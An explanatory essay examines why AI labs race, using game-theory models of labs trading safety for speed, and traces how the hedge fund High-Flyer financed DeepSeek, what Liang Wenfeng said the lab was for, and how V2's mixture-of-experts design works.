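# DeepSeek: a hedge-fund-financed AI lab and the explanations of why labs race

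## Four explanations of why AI labs race, and how to tell them apart

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Until 2026 he paid for it through High-Flyer, his quantitative fund, which uses mathematical models and computers to choose trades. In those years the lab had no outside investors and no revenue target. Liang said he was after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. Around the turn of 2025 DeepSeek published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of two models, V3 and R1, so anyone could download, run and alter them, and nobody could recall them. The releases helped set off a fall in technology shares and a burst of competition among other labs. DeepSeek wasn't under pressure from outside investors for a return, which is a common explanation for the hurry in AI, so it isn't obvious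 why it moved so fast, or whether it was racing at all.

Why labs race affects what could slow AI development. If investors are pushing labs to hurry, changing how labs raise money would ease the pressure. If each lab hurries because it can't safely slow down alone, new funding rules would do little, and only a binding limit on all labs at once would help.

### What counts as racing

Speed alone isn't racing. A lab races when it lets its rivals' progress set its own pace or spending, at some cost to caution. Outsiders can look for three marks of this:

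- The lab moves its release dates in answer to what rivals release.
- It sizes its budget for compute (the chips and computing time that train and run models) by what rivals spend, whatever its own research needs.
- It shortens or skips checks that it would otherwise have run.

Any one of these signs can be misleading. Two labs may release models in the same month because both got new chips the previous summer. A budget may grow because the research became more expensive. A lab that never tested much has no checks to shorten, so that sign is hard to use, especially for a young lab with no earlier standard to compare with.

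*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines an "unsafe development race" more narrowly. Two teams compete in the hope of gaining wealth or power, and the competition leads each to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. They may divert resources away from safety even when both understand the danger. That definition includes the motive, which is the open question in DeepSeek's case, so the three marks above describe only conduct.

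*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a toy model from Carlsmith to explain why racing makes AI development less safe. At any time, a developer knows how to safely handle systems up to some level of capability, and safety research raises that level. Development stays safe while the developer's actual systems are below that level, and the developer has to hold back when the gap is about to close. In a race, a developer loses more by holding back and has less time at each level of capability to study the systems that exist at that level.

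### The four explanations

The **profit explanation** is that labs race because their owners or investors expect to make money from being ahead, whether soon or later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the industry as a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. The explanation is hard to refute because almost any spending can pass for an investment in distant profits. It therefore needs independent evidence that someone expects to make money, such as a revenue plan or a sale of shares.

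The **prestige explanation** is that founders and researchers want recognition for being first or original. Recognition requires an audience, so a lab seeking it would probably publish its work. It would probably also prefer a new method to a cheaper copy of an old one, even if the copy would sell better.

The **national explanation** is that labs race because their people want their country to lead, or because their government pressures them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers the government's side and presumes that the rivals are the United States and China. It argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to lag behind the other country. It also argues that a race would promote secrecy. A lab that gives its models away is therefore an odd fit for the national explanation, though a government might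 also want its country's technology to spread.

In a **coordination trap**, every lab would prefer that all labs slow down, but any lab that slows down alone does worse. Many people call this "Moloch".

The table sets out what one would expect to see under each. Its last row is for a lab that isn't racing.

| | Funding | Release timing | Openness | Response to rivals' advances | Treatment of safety |
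|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Investors, or an owner with a route to revenue | When a release can win customers or help raise money | Closed, unless free models win users or undercut a rival | Price cuts and matching products | As much as customers, courts and regulators make worthwhile |
| Prestige | Any patient backer | As soon as there is a "first" to announce | High | A rush to publish, or a turn to something nobody has done | Checks give way when they would cost priority |
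| National | State money, or private money that officials steer | In step with foreign labs or official occasions | Secret or open, as suits the state | Stronger towards foreign labs than domestic ones | State security rules come first; officials accept other risks rather than lag |
| Coordination trap | Any source; the amount follows rivals' spending | Earlier whenever rivals advance | No clear prediction | Speeds up with rivals, would slow if all slowed | Less than the lab would choose if rivals were bound too |
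| Curiosity (no race) | A patient backer; the amount follows the research | When the work is ready | Whatever suits the research | Little change of pace | Careful or careless, but rivals don't alter it |

Some columns in the table distinguish the explanations better than others. Openness is weak evidence, because a lab might release free models to support its business, build its reputation or serve its country. The absence of outside investors weakens only the simplest version of the profit explanation and is compatible with the other explanations. A lab's response to rivals is more informative, because reacting to American models but not Chinese ones, reacting to everybody and not reacting at all point to different explanations.

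Curiosity has its own row because people can work fast simply to find out whether something is possible. Such a lab might release often, spend heavily and test very little without being in a race, since none of that would depend on what others did. It could still start a race, because rivals who see the release but not the reason for it may speed up anyway. Whether DeepSeek raced is therefore a separate question from whether it made others race.

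Real labs have mixed reasons for racing. Amodei (2026), the head of the American lab Anthropic, touched on the profit, nation and trap explanations within a few paragraphs of his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" and wrote that declining to build AI might place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also proposed that labs slow down together by limiting the rate of progress, which would need industry-wide and then global coordination.

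The essay also shows why a trap is hard to confirm from outside. A lab in a trap would prefer that everyone slow down at once, but that hasn't happened, and any lab can claim this preference without giving anything up. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but observes that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company's worry wasn't enough to delay its stock-market listing. A signature on a binding limit would be better evidence, but so far there is none. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

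### A model of teams that cut corners

Profit, prestige and national ambition are motives. A coordination trap is an arrangement of payoffs that can hold people with any of those motives, so it doesn't compete with the other explanations in the way they compete with each other. A lab that wants prestige may be in a trap, but it isn't in one if it thinks the danger is slight and would be happy to race forever.

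*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of AI races, doesn't specify the prize. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

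A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* = 1. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The reduction also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which falls to zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

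With *µ* at 1.5 and full enmity, the formula gives a 25 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 70 percent for five. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each of the two fully hostile teams knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is about 52 percent, because the leader skimps on safety whenever the runner-up is close. Which of these two conditions is more dangerous depends on enmity and on *µ*. Adding teams also raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a good deal, since a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

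The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses once, without being able to watch its rivals and respond, which matters for the result about information.

### Two labs and no money

In a smaller invented example of the trap, two labs each choose to be careful or fast. Each lab values winning at 10, the other lab's winning at 2, and disaster at 0.

If both labs are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If both are fast, the chances of winning stay even but disaster has probability 0.3, so each can expect 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If only one is fast, disaster has probability 0.2, and otherwise the fast lab wins nine times in ten. The fast lab can then expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 7.36, and the careful lab can expect 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.24.

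Going fast gives a lab a payoff of 7.36 rather than 6 if the other lab is careful, and 4.2 rather than 2.24 if the other goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and get 4.2 each, though each would get 6 if both were careful.

Now change only the value that each lab puts on the other's winning.

| Expected payoff | Rival's win worth 2 | Rival's win worth 6 | Rival's win worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, each lab | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
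| Both fast, each lab | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.65 |
| One fast: the fast lab | 7.36 | 7.68 | 7.92 |
| One fast: the careful lab | 2.24 | 5.12 | 7.28 |

At 9, caution is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so the trap is gone. At 6, a lab does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If it expects a careful rival, it gets 8 by being careful and 7.68 by going fast. If it expects a fast rival, it gets 5.12 by being careful and 5.6 by going fast. Both labs could therefore end up careful or both fast, depending on whether they trust each other to be careful.

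The 10 in the example could be a fortune, a place in the history of science or a national triumph, so a lab with no investors could be in the trap as easily as a listed company. But the motive still matters, because it helps determine how much a lab minds losing. Several firms can share a market, but only one can be first with a discovery, and national rivals may see each other's success as a defeat. So a race for prestige or national success could be harder to stop than one for profit.

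The labs also have to believe the danger is real. With no chance of disaster, two fast labs would get the same 6 as two careful ones, so neither would regret going fast. But if a lab going fast alone faced a chance of disaster above about 35 percent, it would no longer gain by overtaking a careful rival.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the disaster risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pulls ahead only so far before pausing for safety to catch up. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.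 This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous, because that danger arises when a firm can respond only by cutting corners, and here it can make its own restraint depend on what it learns.

In Gan's calibrated scenario, three labs trapped in a race take 18 months to advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not a forecast, but Gan usefully separates two causes of the gap: the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full-speed development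 carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. The second cause accounts for the rest.

Two other results of Gan's apply to a lab that gives its work away. If one lab slows down alone, it achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Actual open releases fall short of that because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too.

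*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. Participants in pairs chose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one that added to their own risk of a setback. The experimenters predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that taste for risk would explain who took chances, but the data supported neither prediction. Exploratory analysis of 338 people found that the other player's last move predicted unsafe choices, and that people who had fallen behind tended to take more chances. This fits the idea that rivals can influence how fast a player moves, but each person risked only a private loss, so the results are weak evidence about behavior when the risk is a shared catastrophe.

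### Moloch and capitalism

The name "Moloch" comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander borrowed it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for what he called multipolar traps, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever sacrifices some other value to get it. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and the value is gone. His examples include arms races, sweatshops and fish farms that pollute the lake they share because no owner gains by filtering alone. A parody, *Meditations on Mot*, blames the world's troubles on a god of insufficient technology, to argue that "lack of coordination" is just as easy to blame for everything. That complaint is fair when the word is used loosely. It doesn't apply to the narrow definition, because the claim that a given lab is in such a trap can be disproved by showing that the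 lab wouldn't want a general slowdown.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes perfectly selfish players, and that making them 95 percent selfish would greatly reduce the problem. In the two-lab example, a lab that gave its rival's payoff 5 percent as much weight as its own would still score higher against a careful rival by going fast (7.47) than by staying careful (6.3). The weight would have to exceed about a third for staying careful to score higher. Concern for everyone outside the two labs could have a larger effect, given how many people a disaster would harm.

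The rival view is that "Moloch" is a mystifying name for capitalism. Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, made this charge after hearing the physicist Max Tegmark explain competition between AI firms as Moloch's trickery. The journalist Garrison Lovely developed the economic argument in a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely places the real divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. The two-lab example shows that a trap can exist without money, but it doesn't settle whether money supplies the incentive in practice, as it does in Gan's model. The two views predict different things about a lab whose funder asks for no return. If capitalism is the cause, such a lab should feel little pressure to hurry, unless its finances hide a commercial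 interest. It should feel as much pressure as any other lab if the cause is a trap.

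## High-Flyer, the trading fund that paid for DeepSeek, 2015 to 2023

High-Flyer didn't ask DeepSeek for an early return, but High-Flyer was itself a commercial business in a very competitive industry. The fund's history helps show how free the lab was from commercial pressure.

Liang was born in 1985 in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In 2008 he and some fellow students began exploring how to trade shares by computer program. In a 2020 interview, published in English in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, High-Flyer's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, said the team taught itself by experiment, purely out of interest. Unlike the founders of most Chinese rivals, none of them came from an American or European hedge fund. Liang opened his first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013, according to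 *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). High-Flyer followed two years later.

Some sources date High-Flyer to 2016 rather than 2015 because the business has two fund managers. According to High-Flyer's website, China's fund industry association has regulated Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management since 2015 and the Ningbo High-Flyer partnership since 2016. The better date for the business as a whole is 2015, which is also when Lu says the brand was created. High-Flyer began managing money for clients in 2017.

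### How the fund traded

High-Flyer looked for patterns in past data to predict which shares would rise. It fed its models prices, trading volumes, economic figures and less conventional data. The models predicted price changes over a set period, and other programs then chose the portfolio and placed the orders.

At first the firm relied mainly on linear models, which add up weighted signals, and on older kinds of machine learning. On October 21, 2016, it took its first live position based on a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers that learns how to combine signals. By the end of 2017 almost all its strategies used AI, according to High-Flyer's own history.

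In an August 2019 speech, which Geopolitechs published in English, Liang said that High-Flyer saw its competitors' results every week and that clients called as soon as it fell behind. The best firms had begun to layer several strategies on the same capital, which required more teams and raised costs much faster than revenue. Liang said High-Flyer had to follow because "If you do not do it, others will." This resembles a coordination trap, although the firms risked only money. Years before he founded an AI lab, Liang had therefore experienced how rivals can set a firm's pace. Lu said that trading strategies were wearing out faster and that High-Flyer put about 70 percent of its annual revenue into research and development.

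### Growth, losses and regulation

High-Flyer's assets passed 20 billion yuan by mid-2020 and reached about 90 billion ($14.1 billion) in September 2021, when it was China's largest quantitative hedge fund, as Bloomberg reported that December. Other reports put the peak at 100 billion or more. This size was itself a problem, because a strategy that does very well with a small sum can stop working when too much money is in the same trades.

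High-Flyer stopped taking new money in November 2021 and apologized to investors the next month for the worst losses in its history. One fund that tried to beat an index of Chinese shares lost 13.1 percent in the last quarter while the index gained 3.6 percent, according to *China's quant funds become victims of their own success* (Shen and Li, 2022). The firm said its AI had picked reasonable shares but timed the trades badly.

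In September 2021 the head of China's securities regulator called the growth of quantitative trading a challenge for the exchanges. Regulators acted more forcefully in February 2024, when the exchanges froze the accounts of Ningbo Lingjun, a rival of High-Flyer, for three days after it sold about $360 million of shares in less than a minute. By then High-Flyer's funds had lost an average of 9.5 percent since the start of the year. Later in 2024 High-Flyer gave up its hedged products, which used derivatives to offset movements of the whole market, and kept those designed to beat an index. Caproasia reports that High-Flyer's head of market operations came under investigation in August 2025 over illegal kickbacks of brokerage commissions.

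The fund recovered in 2025, when its products returned 56.6 percent on average, the second-best result among Chinese quantitative funds with more than 10 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026).

It's less clear how far the assets had fallen. In February 2025, a High-Flyer marketing employee put them at just over 20 billion yuan (Yicai Global, 2025). A month earlier, Lazarus had put them at $8 billion, or nearly 60 billion yuan, and Bloomberg's figure for January 2026 was more than 70 billion yuan. The funds were closed to outside money, and a 56.6 percent return would have turned 20 billion into only 31 billion, so the figures probably count different things. 徐 (2026), in *从梁文锋到王琛*, notes that estimates may mix clients' money with that of the firm and its affiliates, and that outsiders have long thought the firm's own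 share was high.

### What the fund earned

A fund like High-Flyer charges its clients a management fee each year, set as a percentage of the assets it manages for them. It collects this fee whether the assets grow or shrink, and it also takes a share of any gains.

A simple estimate for 2025 starts with 70 billion yuan under management and a 56.6 percent return, for a gain of 39.6 billion. A 20 percent share of that gain is about 7.9 billion. A management fee of 1 to 2 percent adds 0.7 to 1.4 billion, for a total of roughly 8.6 to 9.3 billion yuan, or about $1.2 to $1.3 billion.

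This estimate may well be too high, because it assumes the fund held 70 billion yuan all year, the amount reported in January 2026. If the fund instead grew to that size from about 45 billion through returns alone, the gain would be 25 billion and the 20 percent share about 5 billion yuan, or a little over $700 million, not counting the management fee. That is closer to the figure from Li Minghong, an investment director at a Shanghai fund company, who told Bloomberg that High-Flyer's revenue could have been more than $700 million, assuming a 1 percent management fee and a 20 percent share of gains.

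Both versions use assumed fees, and actual terms may vary between products. The average return also covers only products whose data the firm shares, and may not reflect how much money is in each.

The firm's own money could change the answer more than any of this. High-Flyer's owners keep all of the gain on their own capital, rather than a fifth. If half the assets had belonged to them, the second calculation would give them about 15 billion yuan before costs. None of these sums is DeepSeek's budget, because High-Flyer had to pay for salaries, computers and taxes before it could fund an AI lab.

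### The complaint of small investors

Small investors dominate trading on China's stock market, and many of them resent quantitative funds. One complaint is that the funds profit at small investors' expense.

Lu's interview gives this some support. He said that retail investors often trade on emotion, which leaves patterns in prices and volumes, and that market swings were High-Flyer's largest source of excess returns. The explanation is also consistent with arithmetic. Before costs, investors as a group earn exactly the market's return, so when one fund beats the market, other investors must do worse than the market.

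Liang had replied to this in his 2019 speech, arguing that quantitative funds were taking money that human traders used to make from mispriced shares, and that their competition was making prices more accurate. He said hedge funds didn't take away the return of the market as a whole, which ordinary people could still get by buying the index. High-Flyer also says on its website that it trades against irrational swings and provides liquidity, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell.

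Liang's reply holds for people who buy an index fund and leave it alone, since they lose little to High-Flyer, but not for people who trade often and on impulse. If human traders used to profit from those people's mistakes, a program that replaced the human traders would profit from the same mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of High-Flyer's gain came from small investors and how much from other professionals.

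Small investors also blame quantitative funds for making market falls worse. Jiang, Cao and colleagues recount in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative* that in January 2022 High-Flyer denied rumors of a coordinated sell-off and said the other big managers had denied them too. But funds with similar programs can all sell at once without coordinating. *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that outside shocks and profit-taking started the market's steep fall in July 2026, and that quantitative funds deepened it because many of them followed the same trends and had similar rules for cutting losses.

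High-Flyer's 2021 apology also weakens its claim that it steadies the market. The firm admitted that its models tended to take more risk when prices moved wildly, and that funds' rapid growth had made their strategies similar.

### Ten thousand chips

High-Flyer's computing power grew with its trading. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang says the firm went from one graphics processor, a chip used to train neural networks, to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. In 2019 it registered an AI company, which built Fire-Flyer I, a cluster of 1,100 processors, for about 200 million yuan. Its successor, Fire-Flyer II, cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. High-Flyer began buying these in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. In 2023 no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 graphics processors, according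 to a Chinese press report that 于 cites.

High-Flyer may not have been running all 10,000 processors from the start. In what appears to be its report for 2022, it counts 56.7 million processor-hours at an occupancy of at least 96 percent. That works out to at most about 6,700 processors running around the clock for a year.

The engineers designed Fire-Flyer II for models smaller than the large language models behind chatbots. An, Bi and colleagues explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) that many popular models had fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and needed little memory. So the engineers chose a cheaper version of Nvidia's A100 chip that plugs into a standard server slot, instead of Nvidia's DGX system, which joins its chips with fast links. Their chips ran at about 83 percent of the DGX speed, but each server cost 60 percent as much. The network needed 122 switches instead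 of 1,320, and the whole cluster cost about half as much as a DGX equivalent. When language models became important, the engineers added fast links between pairs of chips. DeepSeek inherited a large stock of chips and a team used to getting good results from cheaper hardware.

Lu and Liang gave different reasons for all this computing power. In 2020 Lu said that it let the firm train more complex trading models and develop strategies faster. In 2023 Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. Each reason suited the speaker's purpose, since Lu was promoting a fund and Liang was recruiting researchers. High-Flyer's use of the cluster suggests mixed motives. About 27 percent of those processor-hours were spare and went to supporting research, and in April 2022 High-Flyer invited users to apply to train their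 own models on the cluster (*开始使用 hfai*, 2022).

Some of Liang's business partners didn't take the plan seriously. One told the Financial Times that Liang was a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who couldn't explain his vision (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). The partners had thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could build a 10,000-chip cluster.

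High-Flyer planned this cluster well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Chinese companies rushed to build their own chatbots, so it can't have been matching their spending. Liang said that GPT-3, which the American lab OpenAI released in 2020, had made it clear that AI would need a lot of compute. But High-Flyer could learn from OpenAI's result without racing it, and it had been adding chips for years before GPT-3.

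### The spin-off of 2023

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models. It named the new organization DeepSeek in May, and the company was founded in Hangzhou in July. Some of the first staff were on loan from High-Flyer. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces the lab to the fund's deep-learning research branch, also called Fire-Flyer.

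Liang said he set up a separate company because large models had no direct connection with trading. Lazarus gives a more political explanation, that High-Flyer was under pressure from regulators and turned towards a technology the government favored. That pressure might have influenced the timing, but it can't explain why High-Flyer took up AI, because the fund had built Fire-Flyer I before the regulator's warning in 2021. ChatGPT had a clearer influence, since Liang said hiring for the lab began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. So another lab's success probably affected when DeepSeek started, even though High-Flyer already had the chips.

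DeepSeek's full Chinese name describes it as a basic-research company, but legally it was an ordinary limited company that could make profits for its owners, with no charity or foundation above it. News reports often call High-Flyer its parent, which is fair as to who paid but can mislead about who was in charge. In January 2026, before any outsider had invested, Bloomberg reported that Liang owned a majority of both businesses. He could therefore decide how much the fund gave the lab and how the lab used it.

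### What High-Flyer's money changed

In the 2023 interview, Liang told Yu that he had approached venture capitalists at first, but many were wary of paying for research because they eventually needed to sell their stakes and wanted products on the market soon. The Huxiu commentary says that he refused outside money for years because he didn't want investors to set his timetable, but the interview suggests that the reluctance was at least partly on the investors' side.

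High-Flyer's backing meant that DeepSeek didn't need outside investors' approval. The lab already had chips and engineers, and it had no deadline for earning revenue or showing results before another funding round. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported in late 2024, before R1's full release, that High-Flyer still paid for everything and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. The remaining commercial motive would be Liang's own hope of distant profits, but he told Yu that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work.

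The lab still depended on the stock market through High-Flyer's results. When the fund lost money in early 2024, DeepSeek had no other major backer. The lab kept going, perhaps because High-Flyer had already bought so many of the chips. July 2026 was a worse month for High-Flyer, and all nine of its products with published results fell by more than 20 percent (李, 2026, *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*). But DeepSeek had completed its first outside financing that June.

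DeepSeek also depended on Liang himself. No outside investor could hurry him, but that also meant none could have voted against him if he had decided to race, skip safety tests, or close the lab and go back to trading.

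## What Liang said DeepSeek was for, and the price war of 2024

Liang explained his plans for DeepSeek at length twice before the lab became famous, both times to Waves, an outlet of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr. The journalist 于 (Lily Yu in English) wrote up both interviews. The first appeared in May 2023, when DeepSeek was a new name with no models. The second appeared in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released a model called V2 and China's largest technology companies slashed their prices. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of the second interview.

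### Curiosity about a hard problem

Yu asked in 2023 why a quantitative fund would want to build large AI models. Liang said that many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI and had tried several fields before succeeding in finance. He said AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next, so for them it was "a question of how, not why." He also wanted to test the conjecture that human thinking might be a process of putting language together, in which case humanlike AGI could come out of language models. DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and investigate what was still mysterious about it.

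Liang accepted that research would be expensive. He said a lab could train a copy of an existing model in a few attempts from published papers and open code, but research takes many experiments, and so more compute and better people. High-Flyer had a research budget, and he could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to charity each year. When Yu pressed him about the cost of the chips, he compared them to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

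Liang showed little interest in applications in either interview. In 2023 he saw no hurry, because he expected start-ups to have openings in applications at any time in the next 20 years. By mid-2024, Waves counted seven leading Chinese start-ups building large models, and DeepSeek was the only one not also pursuing consumer products. Liang said that this was a period of innovation in the technology itself, and that other companies could build products on DeepSeek's models. He had found venture capitalists too impatient in 2023, and a year later he had no short-term plans to raise money. He said that the ban on shipping advanced chips to China was the problem, and that money never had been.

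Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to learning less from the same data. DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, so foreign labs gave it a target, but Liang said that it worked at its own pace.

### Honor, country and postponed profit

Yu asked how DeepSeek would keep an advantage if it gave its discoveries away. Liang answered that secrecy protects such a disruptive technology only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers feel accomplished when others follow their work. He called open release "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one."

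Translators differ over Liang's next line. In ChinaTalk's version, contributing earns the company respect. The English text accompanying 于's earlier interview reads "To give is to receive glory," while Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, describes giving away as "an additional honour." All three versions would fit the prestige explanation. Liang's preference for new methods over copies would also fit, since most Chinese companies were building on the published design of Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

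The honor was also useful for recruiting. Liang said that openness made a company attractive to technical people, and that the best of them wanted to work on the hardest problems. DeepSeek did little publicity, so it needed some other way to attract them. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from a job or degree abroad, and most of its members were recent graduates or doctoral students.

Liang also said that Chinese technology companies had made money from other people's inventions for 30 years, and that the country should now contribute instead of free-riding. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two that people often cited. He argued that somebody in China had to work at the frontier, since many Chinese chip projects struggled because they had no technical community around them and got their information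 second-hand.

This is patriotic, but it doesn't quite fit the national explanation, because Liang mostly described joining a global effort. Someone who wants his country to contribute might not mind much if a foreign team succeeds first. Sun, a media scholar in Sydney, got the impression from the interviews that Liang didn't want to be the poster child of a national project. He also didn't seem in a rush to make money, though Sun adds that this is easier for someone who is already a billionaire.

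Liang hadn't ruled out profit, however. In 2023 he said that DeepSeek could publish most of its results and still commercialize its work in some form. A year later he pointed out that the most profitable American companies had built up deep technical foundations before their big breakthroughs. He added that DeepSeek could make applications if it needed to, and he thought it pointless to judge AI's future profits by internet-era business models. These remarks would suit an owner who expects research to pay eventually. According to leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors two years later that a net profit might be near.

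The coordination trap gets the least support, because Liang did not say in either interview that he wanted AI development to slow down. ChinaTalk observes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

Founders' statements are weak evidence of motive, and Liang had practical reasons to make these. A lab would advertise curiosity and hard problems to young researchers, although Sun notes that Liang also paid very competitive salaries. Talk of Chinese originality is safe and popular in the Chinese press. Even his openness is weaker evidence of motive than a sacrifice would be, because he said DeepSeek lost nothing by it.

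Other people's recollections offer a little evidence of Liang's motives. According to Fortune (2025), the business partner who thought Liang couldn't explain his vision remembered him saying only that he wanted to build his chip cluster and that it would change the game. Someone pitching a plan to make money would presumably have brought figures. But the partner was speaking after DeepSeek's success, when the story of the inarticulate visionary had become attractive. The lab's conduct is better evidence, though it suggests only that DeepSeek was in no hurry for revenue. A year after the 2023 interview, the lab still had no outside investors and still put research ahead of products, as Liang had said it would.

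### How V2 made answers cheaper

DeepSeek released V2 on May 6, 2024, with open weights. Like most language models, it was a transformer, a network of many layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier text. The feed-forward part then processes each token (a short word or part of one) separately. DeepSeek's engineers made both parts cheaper to run.

They replaced most of the feed-forward work with a **mixture of experts**. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many smaller networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, give the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

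1. A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, *u*. Each expert *i* has its own list of the same length, *eᵢ*, which the model learns in training.
2. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how well the token matches the expert. It then converts these matches into positive scores, *sᵢ*, that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores. The others do no work on this token.
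4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's score and adds the results to *u*.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and uses only the two with the highest scores, *E*₁ and *E*₂. For an input *u*, its output is *u* + 0.5*E*₁(*u*) + 0.3*E*₂(*u*). This takes half the computation of running all four experts.

Other labs had used mixtures of experts before, but DeepSeek's version split the experts into smaller pieces, which allows many more combinations for the same amount of computation. A layer that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of the resulting 64 gives more than 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the specialized ones don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

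If a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model get most of the tokens early on, they also get most of the training, and the rest learn very little. DeepSeek added a penalty for uneven use. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) describes another difficulty, which is that tokens have to travel between experts on different chips. V2 limited this traffic by first picking a few chips whose experts matched the token well and then choosing experts only from those chips.

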